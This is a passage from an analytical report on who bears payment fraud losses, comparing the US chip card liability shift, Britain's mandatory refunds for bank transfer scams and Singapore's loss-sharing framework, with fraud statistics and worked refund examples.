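| Restaurants and bars | 2.99 | 13% |
| Petrol stations (exempt) | 5.29 | 1% |

Petrol stations, which the rule did not yet cover, had hardly begun to adopt chip cards, which suggests that liability sped up adoption elsewhere. The comparison is imperfect because petrol pumps are harder to replace than shop terminals. Among the merchants that the rule covered, those with more to lose tended to move faster. On $1 million of magnetic-stripe payments a year, a department store would lose about $2,500 to fraud and a restaurant about $300, so a restaurant owner could reasonably wait until the old terminal wore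 out.

Law professors Cooper and Zywicki argue in *A Chip Off the Old Block or a New Direction* that the liability shift should cost less than ordering every merchant to upgrade at once. It lets each merchant choose between upgrading and paying for fraud, and they argue that merchants know their own costs and risks better than a regulator does. The pattern across merchants in 2016 broadly supports their argument.

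Many merchants could not upgrade in 2015 even if they wanted to, contrary to what the argument assumes. A terminal needed certification before it could accept chips, which took four to six months for more complicated checkout systems. Large chains may have been certified first. A smaller merchant that had bought its terminal and was waiting for certification still had to pay for counterfeits, although the liability could not speed up certification. Visa later gave merchants some relief. From July 2016 issuers could no longer charge back counterfeit payments under $25, and from October 2016 the issuer took the loss after ten counterfeit payments on the same account.

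Across all merchants in the study, fraud losses on in-person payments rose from 1.02 basis points before the shift to 6.88 after it. Total fraud on magnetic-stripe payments did not rise, so most of the increase was losses that moved from issuers to merchants. But losses also rose at petrol stations, from 1.31 to 5.28 basis points, although the rule did not yet apply to them. Hayashi and colleagues suggest that criminals were working harder to exploit magnetic stripes while they still could. Fraud would then have moved to the places with the weakest terminals. However, different payment processors supplied the figures for the two years, which could account for part of the rise.

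Merchants sued Visa, Mastercard, American Express and Discover in 2016, claiming that the four networks had broken competition law by imposing the shift together. Visa and Mastercard agreed in October 2025 to pay $199.5 million to settle, which brought the total from all four networks to $231.7 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Visa, Mastercard Ink $200 Million Deal in Charge-Liability Suit* (2025). Both companies deny wrongdoing, according to Payment Expert's *Visa, Mastercard agree $199.5m deal over chargeback rules* (2025), and the court had not ruled on whether anyone broke the law. A government that imposed the same rule by statute would not face this kind of lawsuit.

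### What happened to fraud in shops

Hayashi's first briefing of 2025 is about whether in-person fraud fell. It separates debit card networks that have traditionally relied on signatures (Visa, Mastercard and Discover) from those that grew out of cash machines and have traditionally required a PIN (such as Star, NYCE and Pulse). In February 2026, the Kansas City Fed published Hayashi's update with figures for 2023. The table shows fraud in basis points of in-person spending.

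| Type of fraud and network | 2015 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards, Visa and Mastercard type | 9.0 | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| Counterfeit cards, PIN networks | 3.2 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Lost or stolen cards, Visa and Mastercard type | 1.6 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Lost or stolen cards, PIN networks | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.2 |

On Visa and Mastercard-type networks, counterfeit fraud fell to 6.6 basis points in 2017, then returned to its starting level. The update reports a fall of 0.9 basis points from 2021 to 2023, which implies a slightly lower 2021 figure than the table shows. On PIN networks, counterfeit fraud rose to 4.4 basis points in 2017 before falling. Fraud with lost or stolen cards almost tripled on Visa and Mastercard-type networks between 2015 and 2021. In Australia and France, counterfeit fraud in 2021 was around 0.1 basis points for credit and debit cards combined.

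These results seem to contradict the card industry's account. One consultant quoted in *EMV at 10* credits the shift with nearly eliminating counterfeit fraud. Visa (2018) announced that such fraud had dropped by 76% between December 2015 and December 2017, but that figure covers only merchants that had finished upgrading. Across all American merchants, counterfeit fraud fell by 46%, according to a later Visa update reported by PYMNTS, a payments news site. The figure for all merchants is the better measure because criminals who could no longer use a fake card at one shop could try another. Visa's early figures also end near the low point in Hayashi's series, and they include credit cards, which Hayashi's briefings leave out.

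Hayashi's data leave out credit cards, which is a serious gap because counterfeit fraud on them may have changed differently. The data also cover only banks with at least $10 billion in assets, which account for more than two-thirds of debit card spending. These banks did not report how their customers' spending divided between shops and online purchases, so Hayashi assumed that it matched the industry average. She also counted all fraud with lost or stolen cards as in-person fraud. Some of it may have happened online, and because online spending was growing quickly, this could exaggerate the near-tripling. It would not explain the counterfeit figures, since a fake card is useful mainly in a shop or at a cash machine.

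### Stripes, skimming and missing PINs

Counterfeiting continued because American chip cards kept their magnetic stripes. Criminals attach skimmers, small devices that copy the stripe, to cash machines, petrol pumps and shop terminals. They then write the data onto a card with a deliberately damaged chip. The copy still works at terminals without a chip reader, and a chip terminal may read the stripe instead when the damaged chip fails.

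Hayashi thinks skimming may explain part of the rise in counterfeiting after 2017. The evidence for the timing is weak, because the sharp increase in skimming she cites came in 2022 and 2023, when counterfeiting on networks like Visa's and Mastercard's was already easing. Still, criminals must have been exploiting the remaining magnetic stripe payments more intensively. If stripe payments made up a fifth of in-person spending in 2021 and accounted for nearly all the counterfeiting, their fraud rate would have been about 45 basis points, compared with less than 10 in 2015.

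A merchant pays for counterfeit fraud at a terminal with no chip reader, and the issuer generally pays when a chip terminal falls back on the magnetic stripe. The Federal Reserve Board's official survey for 2023, *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)*, found that merchants bore about 57% of counterfeit losses on ordinary debit cards on the Visa and Mastercard type of network, while issuers bore about 19%. This suggests that terminals without chip readers were still a bigger problem than damaged chips eight years after the shift. Some merchants apparently found it cheaper or easier to pay for the fraud than to install chip readers.

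Stolen cards are a separate problem, which requiring a PIN could have reduced. The networks dropped even the signature requirement in 2018, so a thief could often use a stolen card without forging a signature. Some PIN networks have begun to allow small payments without a PIN. In the 2018 study, few disputes over PIN payments reached merchants, whether the terminal read the chip or the stripe, and the chip added little protection when the customer entered a PIN. That finding covers only losses passed to merchants, and the study did not have figures for all PIN fraud.

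Cooper and Zywicki argue against requiring PINs. They think a payment system should accept some fraud when preventing it would cost more than the fraud itself, and that PINs slow customers down and will soon be obsolete. They also doubt the motives of the large merchants that lobbied for PINs. A merchant with a chip terminal does not usually cover fraud committed with stolen cards, but it has often paid lower fees when customers used a PIN.

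The 2023 figures allow a rough check of the argument about cost. The average in-person payment on debit networks of the Visa and Mastercard type was about $33. Reducing fraud with lost and stolen cards to the PIN networks' rate would save less than one cent per payment, and reducing all in-person fraud to their rate, from 14.2 to 5.1 basis points, would save about three cents. If a customer's time is worth $20 an hour, five extra seconds at the till are worth nearly as much. So Cooper and Zywicki could well be right about PINs for every purchase, but the case for requiring them on large purchases is stronger, because the possible loss is larger and entering a PIN takes no longer.

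Some card issuers have as much reason to avoid PINs as merchants have to want them, because they collect higher fees when a debit payment does not run on a PIN network. In 2023, on payments exempt from federal fee caps, mostly made with smaller banks' cards, merchants paid 27 cents per payment on PIN networks and 62 cents on networks of the Visa and Mastercard type. The caps had removed this difference for most large banks' debit cards, on which merchants paid 24 cents on PIN networks and 22 cents on the others. The networks' decision to leave PINs out is therefore weak evidence that PINs were not worth having.

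### Who bears the losses now

The shift moved losses to merchants as intended. On debit networks of the Visa and Mastercard type, merchants' losses from in-person fraud were 7.9 basis points in 2021, compared with 4.3 for issuers. On PIN networks, issuers still lost more than merchants. Across all debit and prepaid cards in the Federal Reserve Board's survey, issuers' share of fraud losses fell from 59.8% in 2011 to 28.3% in 2023, while merchants' share rose from 38.3% to 49.9%. These shares include online fraud, and the Board attributes much of the merchants' increase to the growth of online shopping.

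Issuers spent more per payment on prevention in 2023 (2.8 cents) than in 2011, even though their share of losses had fallen. But fraud had grown so much that their own losses per payment were higher too, so they still had good reason to spend.

Cardholders' share of fraud losses rose most sharply, from less than 2% in 2011 to 21.8% in 2023. Prepaid cards, on which customers bear more than half of all losses, raise the average. On ordinary debit cards on networks like Visa and Mastercard, the share was about 14%. Neither federal law nor the networks' rules on customers' liability changed between 2011 and 2021. Hayashi suggests that customers may have reported fraud later or that issuers may have become stricter about refunds, but says the cause is unknown. If issuers did become stricter, customers have been bearing some losses that the law was supposed to protect them from, and issuers' losses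 understate how much fraud they failed to stop.

### Did fraud move online?

In the 2023 survey, the Federal Reserve Board repeats the common view that chips pushed American card fraud from shops to the internet. That shift did happen in many other countries, where online fraud rates rose sharply soon after chips arrived in the 2000s.

In *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States*, Hayashi (2025) found that fraud on American debit card payments made online, by phone or by post was already growing before chip cards arrived and did not speed up afterwards. On networks like Visa and Mastercard, the fraud rate rose from 14.3 basis points in 2013 to 16.9 in 2015, before chips could have had much effect. It rose by less than 2 basis points in the next two years and by slightly more than 2 in the two years after that. On the PIN networks, the rate rose by more than 6 basis points before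 the liability shift and by less than 3 in the two years after it.

Hayashi's first explanation is that criminals had less reason than in Europe to move from shops to online fraud, because magnetic stripes and stolen cards still worked in American shops. The second is that American merchants and banks had better tools against online fraud by 2015 than their counterparts in other countries had when those countries adopted chips. Australia's online fraud rate stayed above 20 basis points until 2019, and France's until 2020.

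Other estimates fit better with the common view that fraud moved online. Hayashi and colleagues cited Federal Reserve figures showing that fraud on remote payments rose sharply between 2015 and 2016, from 15.5 to 18.7 basis points for credit cards and from 14.7 to 17.8 for debit cards. The credit card figure matters because Hayashi's later briefings do not cover credit cards. Some fraud probably did move online, but in-person fraud on the main debit networks did not fall between 2015 and 2021, so fraud there cannot simply have moved from in-person to remote payments.

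Much of the apparent movement comes from the growth of online shopping. Online and other remote spending on debit networks of the Visa and Mastercard type grew from $360 billion in 2011 to $1.8 trillion in 2021. At a constant fraud rate of 15 basis points, losses would have grown from $540 million to $2.7 billion even if no criminal had changed methods. The rate itself has kept rising since. By 2023 it was higher on both types of American network than in Australia (19.2 basis points) or the European Economic Area (10.3).

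### The opposite shift for online payments

American merchants can pass their losses from online fraud back to the card issuer by using 3D Secure, which asks the customer to confirm a purchase, for example with a one-time password or a fingerprint. If the customer passes the check and the payment turns out to be fraudulent, the issuer bears the loss. This makes some sense, because the issuer knows the customer and can decide how strict the check should be.

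Merchants in Australia, Britain and the EU use 3D Secure widely, but American merchants have been slower to adopt it, probably partly because the extra check can lose them sales. On debit networks like Visa's and Mastercard's, online fraud cost American merchants 13.4 basis points in 2021, or about 27 cents on a $200 order. If a shop earns $40 on such an order and the check makes one customer in 100 give up, the shop loses an average of 40 cents per order. It would do better to check only suspicious orders, or to accept the fraud. The card issuer gains nothing by persuading the shop to check every order, because the issuer would then be liable for any fraud that got through.

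Like the chip rule, 3D Secure lets a merchant escape liability by using a particular tool, even if overall fraud doesn't fall. The chip rule was effective at getting terminals into shops. But once a merchant had a certified terminal, the rule gave it no further reason to look for fake cards, and Visa's version gave it no reason to ask for PINs. The issuers and networks that could have removed magnetic stripes or required PINs had to weigh the fraud against slower payments and the fees they might lose.

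Nobody knows how much fraud there would have been without chips. Criminals were already moving to the United States before 2015, so counterfeiting might have risen well above 9 basis points if every shop had kept its old terminal. There is fairly strong evidence that the rule caused merchants to install chip terminals, but much weaker evidence that it reduced total fraud, and for debit cards on the largest networks the total fraud rate rose.

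## Britain's mandatory refunds for bank transfer scams

Since 7 October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund most victims of domestic bank transfer scams. A bank must pay for the scams that get past its controls, even if those controls are good. It can't avoid this duty by buying a particular tool, as American merchants could avoid liability under the chip card rule by installing a terminal. On a like-for-like measure, first-year losses were about 21% below their 2023 level, and firms spent more on prevention. It is less clear how much of the fall the duty caused and how much of the fraud moved elsewhere.

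### From a voluntary code to a legal duty

Britain first tried a voluntary code, starting in May 2019. Member banks promised to refund customers who fell for authorised push payment scams unless an exception applied, for example because the customer had ignored a warning. The firm that received the payment generally paid none of the refund. By 2022 the code covered about 90% of the relevant payments. According to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), members refunded 68% of their customers' losses in 2023, while firms outside the code, excluding TSB, which had its own refund guarantee, refunded 17%.

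Parliament then required the Payment Systems Regulator to make refunds compulsory. The duty covers payments made by individuals, very small businesses and small charities through Faster Payments, Britain's near-instant transfer system. The Bank of England applies similar rules to CHAPS, the system for large same-day payments.

| Term | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who pays | The sending firm and the receiving firm bear half each |
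| Cap | £85,000 per claim, though a firm may choose to refund more |
| Excess | The sending firm may hold back up to £100 |
| Deadline for the firm | Five business days, or up to 35 if it needs more information |
| Deadline for the victim | 13 months after the last payment to the scammer |
| Main exclusions | Payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, transfers between the victim's own accounts, transfers within one payment firm, ordinary disputes with sellers |

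The duty is close to strict liability. Customers must consider clear warnings, report a scam promptly, answer the firm's reasonable questions and agree to a police report. Under the main exception, a firm may refuse a refund only if the customer failed to do one of these things through gross negligence, which is much worse than ordinary carelessness. Neither this exception nor the excess applies to customers whose vulnerability made it materially harder for them to protect themselves.

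The regulator first proposed a refund cap of £415,000, then cut it to £85,000 in September 2024. It expected the change to remove about £30 million of protection a year. The first-year figure was £4.9 million, according to Frontier Economics' technical report, because only 108 accepted claims exceeded the cap and some banks voluntarily refunded more. That figure may rise as victims of large investment scams discover the fraud.

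### One claim, worked through

Suppose the retired teacher from the earlier example sent the £30,000 by Faster Payments to two mule accounts in Britain, £18,000 to an account at one payment firm and £12,000 to an account at another. The teacher reports the scam to the bank, which must notify both receiving firms within two hours. If the bank accepts the claim, it refunds the £30,000 within five business days. It then collects £9,000 from the first firm and £6,000 from the second, and bears the remaining £15,000. If the bank applies the full excess, the teacher gets £29,900.

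Small changes to the facts can greatly change the refund. If the teacher had lost £100,000, the bank would have to refund only £85,000. If the adviser had persuaded the teacher to open an account at a cryptocurrency exchange and send the money there, the bank might owe nothing. The teacher could argue that the scammer really controlled that account, but firms disagree about such cases.

The 13-month limit on claims could matter even more. Refundee, a company that pursues claims for victims, gave the evaluators data on 594 investment scams, which suggest that victims may take as long as 18 months on average to report them. People who hire a claims company may be slower to report than most victims, but the limit could still exclude many victims of investment scams, the kind that synthetic celebrity advertisements promote.

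### How the evaluators measured the change

The Payment Systems Regulator commissioned Frontier Economics, a consultancy, to evaluate the refund requirement. The regulator legally required 23 payment firms, which handle 95% of Faster Payments, to provide data. Frontier also received 15 responses to a voluntary survey and held 25 interviews, 11 of them with payment firms.

They compared April to December 2023 with October 2024 to September 2025, and treated the nine months in between as a transition because firms already knew the final rules and were preparing for them. They dated each scam by when the victim sent the money. They counted only scams reported within six months, because many victims report late. These scams made up 80% of the reported value in the earlier period.

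Scam losses peak every summer, and the earlier period contains all four summer months but only five others, so a simple comparison would exaggerate the fall. After adjusting for this with a regression, Frontier Economics estimated that losses fell by £6.1 million a month, or £73 million a year. Starting the transition three months earlier raises the monthly estimate to £7.0 million, and starting it three months later lowers it to £5.5 million. Losses also fell from £181 to £116 for every £1 million sent, so the decline was not just the result of people making fewer transfers.

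The cause is harder to establish because the duty applied to every firm at once, which left no control group, and the evaluators thought other countries differed too much to serve as one. Other rules also changed at about the same time. From 30 October 2024 the government let firms hold suspicious payments for longer, and many smaller firms had to start checking payees' names in 2023 and 2024. On the other hand, scams might have grown without the duty, partly because criminals had better AI tools, in which case the duty prevented more than £73 million of fraud.

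The Payment Systems Regulator announced that losses had fallen by £73 million a year "due to the policy". Frontier Economics claims only that the refund duty caused at least part of the fall. Its argument depends on whether the firms whose liability increased the most also changed the most.

### What payment firms built

The duty changed liability much more for some firms than for others. For a £30,000 scam that qualifies for a full refund, the typical change was as follows.

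| Payment firm | Cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|
| Sending firm in the voluntary code | Up to £30,000 | £15,000 |
| Sending firm outside the code | Usually nothing | £15,000 |
| Receiving firm, in the code or not | Usually nothing | £15,000 |

Code members that had been refunding their customers in full now bear less of the cost when those customers send money to scammers. If firms invest in response to liability, most new work should have gone into stopping mule accounts, and firms outside the code should also have done more to protect their own customers. The interviews broadly support both predictions.

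One firm outside the code had previously refunded customers only when they complained or when it had failed badly. It estimated that compulsory refunds could cost it £15 million to £20 million a year, and called this expected cost "the main driver behind the investment" it then made in preventing these scams. Its chief executive led a review of all its controls against them. The firm built new machine-learning models, began holding suspicious payments while staff investigated, and monitored incoming money more closely. It also rewrote its warnings and the messages customers see when a payee's name does not match. Its losses were about 50% below the forecast even though it was handling many more payments, but the forecast may have been too high.

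A large code member, by contrast, said the duty did not change its existing plans for a new detection model, better warnings and a specialist team to review risky payments. But the equal split made it easier to get money for work on mule accounts. The firm bought a new system to monitor incoming payments, and said it would not otherwise have made major changes there while another large project was under way.

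Of the 23 firms, 20 reported better monitoring of customers' outgoing payments, the most common change. About 15 changed their warnings, and about 12 intervened with customers more often. Some of these interventions take several calls and last for hours. Eight firms began holding risky payments.

Receiving firms looked for patterns that suggest a mule account and froze suspicious money sooner. Some used machine learning to screen new customers and refused accounts to applicants who seemed too risky. Several also looked for "second-generation" mules, who receive money from another mule instead of directly from the victim. Sending firms still got back only 16% of the value of eligible claims, and the smaller ones about 5% or 6%.

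Some firms supplied their own figures on the results of particular measures. One bank introduced new detection rules and a notice in its app showing whether it was really calling the customer, and reports of scammers impersonating the bank fell by more than 70%. The notice would help against a cloned voice as much as a human one, because the customer doesn't have to judge how the caller sounds. Another bank spent £3.6 million on staff and detected 53% of attempted scam payments by value in 2025, but it had been investing since 2021, well before the refund duty began.

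The evaluators also counted the areas in which each firm had significantly increased its activity. Firms outside the code averaged about eight and code members about seven. The difference was clearer for payment delays, which six of the 12 firms outside the code had introduced or changed, compared with two of the 11 members. The evaluators used judgement to classify the firms' written answers, so the interviews are better evidence than the counts.

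Firms across the market spent an estimated extra £31 million to £42 million a year on prevention. The evaluators scaled this up from figures supplied by only 17 firms, and when a firm could not say how much of a cost was due to the policy, they assumed 50% or 80%. It is fairly certain that the policy increased this spending, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

Liability did less to make firms share information. The two-hour rule brought receiving firms into cases sooner, and smaller firms became more involved. But a scammer blocked by one firm can still open an account at another, and efforts to require real-time data sharing have stalled. A firm that joins a sharing system gains little until many others do, and small firms face relatively high costs.

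Since October 2023 the regulator has also published fraud and refund figures for the 14 largest banking groups, hoping that the worst performers would lose customers and be embarrassed into improving. Most interviewees did not mention the figures until asked. Firms used them mainly to compare themselves with competitors, and Frontier Economics found no clear evidence that poorly ranked banks lost more customers. A few smaller firms worried about bad press or attention from supervisors, but for most firms the prospect of paying refunds mattered far more.

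### Which firms cut fraud the most

Before refunds became mandatory, the receiving firms with the highest fraud rates took in 25 to 40 times as much scam money, relative to all incoming payments, as those with the lowest. The five worst receiving firms then cut their rates by 52% to 94%, while the five best cut theirs by at most 23%, and some did not improve at all. Among sending firms, the five worst cut their rates by 43% to 88%, while changes at the five best ranged from a 36% fall to a 64% rise.

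Frontier Economics takes this as evidence that the duty worked, because the firms with the most fraud had the most to lose. There are other possible explanations. A firm that criminals happened to target heavily in 2023 would probably have looked better later anyway, and a firm with poor controls can improve more cheaply than one with good controls. But the initial differences were probably too large to be mostly luck, and several of these firms say they acted because of the refunds. Together, this evidence makes a reasonably good case that the duty reduced fraud at the firms with the most of it.

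Before 2024, neither Code members nor other firms had to pay for the scam money they received, yet Code members generally received less of it. This suggests that liability was not the only influence. Code members' managers may have cared more about fraud, or their older customers' accounts may have been harder for criminals to exploit.

### Why UK Finance reported more scams

UK Finance's figures for 2025 seem to contradict the evaluation. Consumers' losses from these scams through Faster Payments within Britain rose by 20%, from £384 million to £461 million.

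The two sets of figures differ mainly in how they date a scam. UK Finance counts it in the year the payment firm closes the claim, while the evaluators count it when the victim pays. For example, if someone sent money to a fake investment scheme in early 2024 and the bank closed the claim in mid-2025, UK Finance includes the loss in 2025, even though the victim paid before the refund duty began. When Frontier Economics regrouped its own data by claim date and excluded investment scams from UK Finance's figures, the two sources showed similar trends.

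This shows that the data are consistent, but slow reporting of investment scams cannot explain the whole contradiction. Even without those scams, UK Finance's claims were 21% higher in the second half of 2025 than in the second half of 2023. Romance scams also take a long time to emerge, which may explain some of the rest, or the fall in fraud may have begun to fade.

The number of scam payments partly supports that explanation. It averaged 39,600 a month before the duty and 34,700 afterwards, but by June 2025 it had reached 44,600, above the 2023 peak. Most of the increase came from small purchase scams, in which the victim pays for goods that never arrive. Scammers also split large payments into smaller ones to avoid the new controls, so the number of victims probably rose by less. Total losses stayed lower on average, but it will take a second year of data to show whether the improvement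 lasted.

### How much victims get back

Victims recovered 65% of their losses after the duty began, compared with 54% before. The rate rose from 64% to 73% at former code members and from 16% to 35% at other firms. The Payment Systems Regulator's dashboard (2026) shows a higher rate, with firms refunding 88% of losses, or £316 million, from October 2024 to March 2026. But it counts only claims that firms accepted as eligible, about 301,500 of the 438,300 they received. The 65% includes many losses that the rule excludes, such as payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, so it better reflects what victims as a whole recover.

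Refunds reached £72.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, the highest quarterly total since the duty began, but fraud is not necessarily rising again. The dashboard excludes payments made before October 2024, so its early figures included few of the scams that take a year to discover.

Whether victims get their money back still depends heavily on their bank. Refund rates ranged from 21% to 94%, though differences in record-keeping explain some of the gap. One firm outside the old code rejected 28% of claims by value because it judged that the victims had not taken enough care, while most large firms rejected less than 1% on those grounds. Firms classed between 2% and 38% of claimants as vulnerable. These choices affect prevention as well as fairness, since a firm that rejects more claims has less to gain from stopping scams. Victims can appeal to the Financial Ombudsman Service, but appealing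 takes time and effort.

### Where fraud may have moved

Scams that send money directly abroad are outside the rule, and they grew quickly. Consumers lost an estimated £21 million to them in 2023 and £60 million in 2025, while the number of cases rose from 3,200 to 11,900. Losses had been fairly stable from 2020 to 2023, so the timing is consistent with scammers switching to payments the rule doesn't cover. If the rule caused the whole £39 million increase, that increase offset more than half of the £73 million reduction. However, the figures are based on when claims were made, and some of the growth would probably have happened anyway.

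The evidence on cryptocurrency is more mixed. Scam payments to exchanges rose from about £59 million in 2023 to £153 million in 2025, but they were already growing before the regulator settled the final rules. They grew fastest while firms were preparing for the refund duty, then fell slightly after it began. These estimates come from only 13 firms. Many of the payments are also in the main fraud data, so adding the whole increase to total losses would count some of it twice.

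Scams between accounts at the same payment firm rose from under 2,000 cases to nearly 18,000, though losses grew much less. Total losses from unauthorised fraud hardly changed, from £709 million in 2023 to £703 million in 2025. Within that total, card fraud rose by £44 million and fraud through online and telephone banking fell by £48 million.

Most people the evaluators interviewed believed that criminals had changed methods, and one compared fraud to a balloon that bulges elsewhere when squeezed. *Who pays for payment fraud?* (Balasubramaniam, Mosk and Uettwiller, 2025), which Frontier Economics also cites, studied 1.19 million posts on criminal forums and found that discussion of ways around security tools increased after firms introduced them. This evidence makes some displacement very likely, but does not show how much of it the British duty caused.

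Many firms said their new monitoring also caught other kinds of fraud. But some smaller firms said they had moved engineers and analysts away from work on other fraud because scam refunds showed up immediately in their accounts.

### Careless customers and false claims

There is little sign so far that refunds have made people careless, as critics warned before the duty began. Firms rejected only about 3% of claims because the customer had taken too little care over the first 18 months, and 2% in early 2026. The share of claims from people who had claimed before rose, but no faster than it had before the duty.

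Rejections are a poor measure of carelessness, though. Gross negligence is hard to prove, and one bank told regulators that it had never used the exception because the threshold was so high. Nobody recorded a comparable figure before the duty began. A better reason to doubt that moral hazard had much effect in the first year is that most people didn't know about the refunds, so the protection couldn't have made them careless. In a survey in January 2025, only 24% of consumers had heard of the policy, and about half of victims had not tried to get their money back.

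This may change as more people receive refunds. In the same survey, 53% of those who had already received one were confident of getting another, compared with 25% of people who had never been scammed. Banks worry most about small purchases, such as trainers from a stranger on Facebook Marketplace, where checking the seller is a nuisance and the possible loss is modest. Carelessness would probably appear first in purchase scams, and their number has risen by more than 10% since the duty began, though the increase could have other causes, including more online selling.

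Proven false claims are also uncommon, at 0.5% of claims by value. Suspected false claims rose from about 1,500 to 2,600 a quarter among 18 firms, but a few firms accounted for the increase.

As with card disputes, the split may weaken the checks on such claims, because the sending firm decides whether to refund but bears only half the cost. Some small receiving firms complained that larger banks were unwilling to investigate low-value claims more thoroughly. Refunding a few hundred pounds may cost a large bank less than paying staff to investigate the claim, even when the receiving firm has evidence worth considering.

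### Delayed payments and smaller firms

Firms now ask more questions and freeze more payments. This can stop a scam, but it can also delay wages or a house purchase, and one consumer organisation described how a frozen account harmed a housebound customer who relied on online banking. There is no good estimate of how often firms stop genuine payments, because they supplied no comparable figures. The number of Faster Payments grew by 12% in the first year, so the extra checks have not driven people away from the system, but that growth is a poor measure of the harm to customers whose payments were wrongly blocked.

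Total refund costs did not rise, because lower fraud offset higher refund rates. Individual firms saved as much as £14 million a year or paid as much as £18 million more. The increase was less than 0.5% of revenue for most firms, but it exceeded 1% for three and reached 2.6% for one. The evaluators calculate that a loss of that size would cut a typical bank's profit by about 6.5%.

A small firm also has to process claims through several systems. Large banks mostly use one run by UK Finance, the payment system's operator runs another, and some firms still send claims by email. The financial technology company Tred left the market at the start of 2025 and named the refund duty as a major reason, according to the technical report. The Payment Systems Regulator's statement that there is no evidence of the duty driving firms out is therefore too strong, although this is only one departure and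 insolvencies have remained stable.

### Do the benefits exceed the costs?

Refunds transfer money from payment firms to victims, so only the reduction in fraud counts as a gain. Firms spend an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention, claims handling and reporting. Subtracting this from the £73 million reduction in fraud leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million.

Together, two adjustments nearly cancel that benefit. Frontier Economics adds £18 million, assuming that scams not yet reported fell at the same rate as the others. If it also attributes the whole £39 million rise in international scams to the duty, the result is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. None of the evaluation's totals include the cost of delays and other inconvenience to customers, which the regulator had estimated at £6 million to £25 million a year before the duty began.

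The evaluators' figures also leave out other benefits, such as the distress people avoid when a scam fails and any growth in fraud that the duty prevented. The evaluators think the true net benefit is probably positive, which is plausible, but their figures don't establish it. The evidence that the duty changed what firms built is much stronger than the evidence that society benefited overall.

### Platforms where scams begin

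Payment firms are reaching the limits of what they can detect. One told the evaluators that prevention of small, one-off purchase scams was "almost non-existent", because nothing about such a payment looks unusual and an alert for each one would overwhelm its staff. An online marketplace has more information, such as the seller's history.

Platforms pay no share of the refunds, although about two-thirds of these scams begin online, according to both UK Finance and the regulator's data that Frontier Economics cites. Many people the evaluators interviewed thought it was a mistake to put the cost on payment firms alone. The evaluators did not test whether charging platforms would work better, because the regulator had not asked them to. The British results give some reason to think it would, since receiving firms also paid nothing before October 2024, and many of them improved their controls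 once they had to pay half.

Payment firms have long wanted technology companies to contribute, and the head of the Payment Systems Regulator has called for a "step-change" in how technology and telephone companies deal with scams. The regulator promised to publish new data by the end of 2026 on which platforms scammers use. Judging by the effect of publishing banks' figures, this may inform the debate without changing platforms' behaviour much.

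Britain tackles scam advertisements mainly through regulation. In July 2026 Ofcom, the communications regulator, published proposals on fraudulent advertising under the Online Safety Act 2023. The Act sets out duties for the largest social media and search services to use proportionate systems to keep fraudulent paid advertisements away from users, and to remove any they become aware of quickly. Ofcom can fine a company that breaks its duties under the Act up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

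A fine that large could motivate a platform to stop scam advertisements. But the regulation is fault-based, so a platform with adequate systems owes nothing when one gets through. The size of a fine also doesn't depend directly on what victims lost, and the money doesn't go to them or to the banks that refunded them. If the retired teacher's £30,000 scam began with an advertisement on a platform that met Ofcom's standards, the three payment firms would still pay the whole refund. EU law, by contrast, will let payment firms recover some refunds from platforms.

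## Loss sharing in Singapore and Australia when a duty is broken

Singapore and Australia have both written rules that cover other companies as well as banks, but a company generally pays only if it broke a duty. In Singapore, a telephone company can owe a phishing victim a refund. In Australia, an online platform could owe one too once most of the duties begin on 31 March 2027. British payment firms, by contrast, have to refund scams even when their controls were good.

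### Singapore's order of payment

Since 16 December 2024, Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework has divided losses from some phishing scams among banks, telephone companies and customers. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, which supervises banks, and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which supervises telephone companies, issued it as guidelines. They added the last of the banks' five duties after a public consultation, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

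| Company | Duty |
|---|---|
| Bank | Block high-risk actions, such as adding a payee, for 12 hours after someone activates a digital token (the part of a banking app that approves payments) |
| Bank | Alert the customer immediately to a new token or a high-risk action |
| Bank | Alert the customer immediately to outgoing payments |
| Bank | Offer a way to report fraud at any hour, and a "kill switch" with which customers can freeze their own accounts |
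| Bank | Watch for payments that quickly drain an account, and block or hold them |
| Telephone company | Accept texts that show a business name as the sender only from authorised bulk texting companies |
| Telephone company | Block such texts from any other source |
| Telephone company | Filter out texts that contain known malicious links |

In Singapore, liability for losses follows a fixed order, which officials call a waterfall. A bank that fails any of its duties refunds the whole loss, a minister told parliament in an answer reproduced in the Leader of the Opposition's *Ensuring Government's Shared Responsibility Framework for Equitable Sharing of Losses* (2023). If the bank met all its duties but the telephone company failed one, the telephone company refunds the whole loss. If both met their duties, the customer bears the loss, according to Mothership's *S'pore banks & telcos may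 have to share losses of scams* (2023).

Suppose a customer with S$40,000 in the bank gets a text that appears to be from a parcel company, follows the link to a fake bank page, and enters a login and passcode. A scammer uses them to activate a token on another phone. If the bank lets the scammer add a payee and send S$30,000 an hour later, it has broken the 12-hour rule and must refund the money.

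Now suppose the bank enforces the wait and sends its alerts, but the customer sleeps through them and the scammer sends the money at 8.30 the next morning. The bank has met its duties. It does not have to hold the payment, because the surveillance duty applies only when an account held at least S$50,000 and more than half of that is leaving within 24 hours. If the telephone company accepted the text from an unauthorised source, or failed to filter a link it should have blocked, it refunds the S$30,000. Otherwise the customer loses the full amount.

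A scammer can also avoid the telephone company's filters. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) reports that phishing continues through Apple's iMessage, which carries messages over the internet. A telephone company has no duty to filter those messages, and Apple owes no refunds under the framework. The customer then bears the loss unless the bank broke a duty.

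### Most scams fall outside the framework

The framework covers unauthorised transactions that result from phishing, according to IMDA's *Public consultation on Shared Responsibility Framework for phishing scams* (2023), so the retired teacher who chose to send £30,000 to a fake investment scheme would get nothing from it. It also excludes scams that use malicious software and scams that don't take place through a digital channel, according to the consultancy Deloitte. A customer who reads a passcode aloud to a cloned voice on the telephone is therefore not covered, even though the resulting payment may be unauthorised.

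With these exclusions, the framework could apply to at most about one in five of the scams that Singapore's police recorded in the first half of 2026, because victims made the transfer themselves in 80.8% of them. Investment scams, in which victims usually send the money themselves, accounted for S$169.8 million of the S$410.6 million lost.

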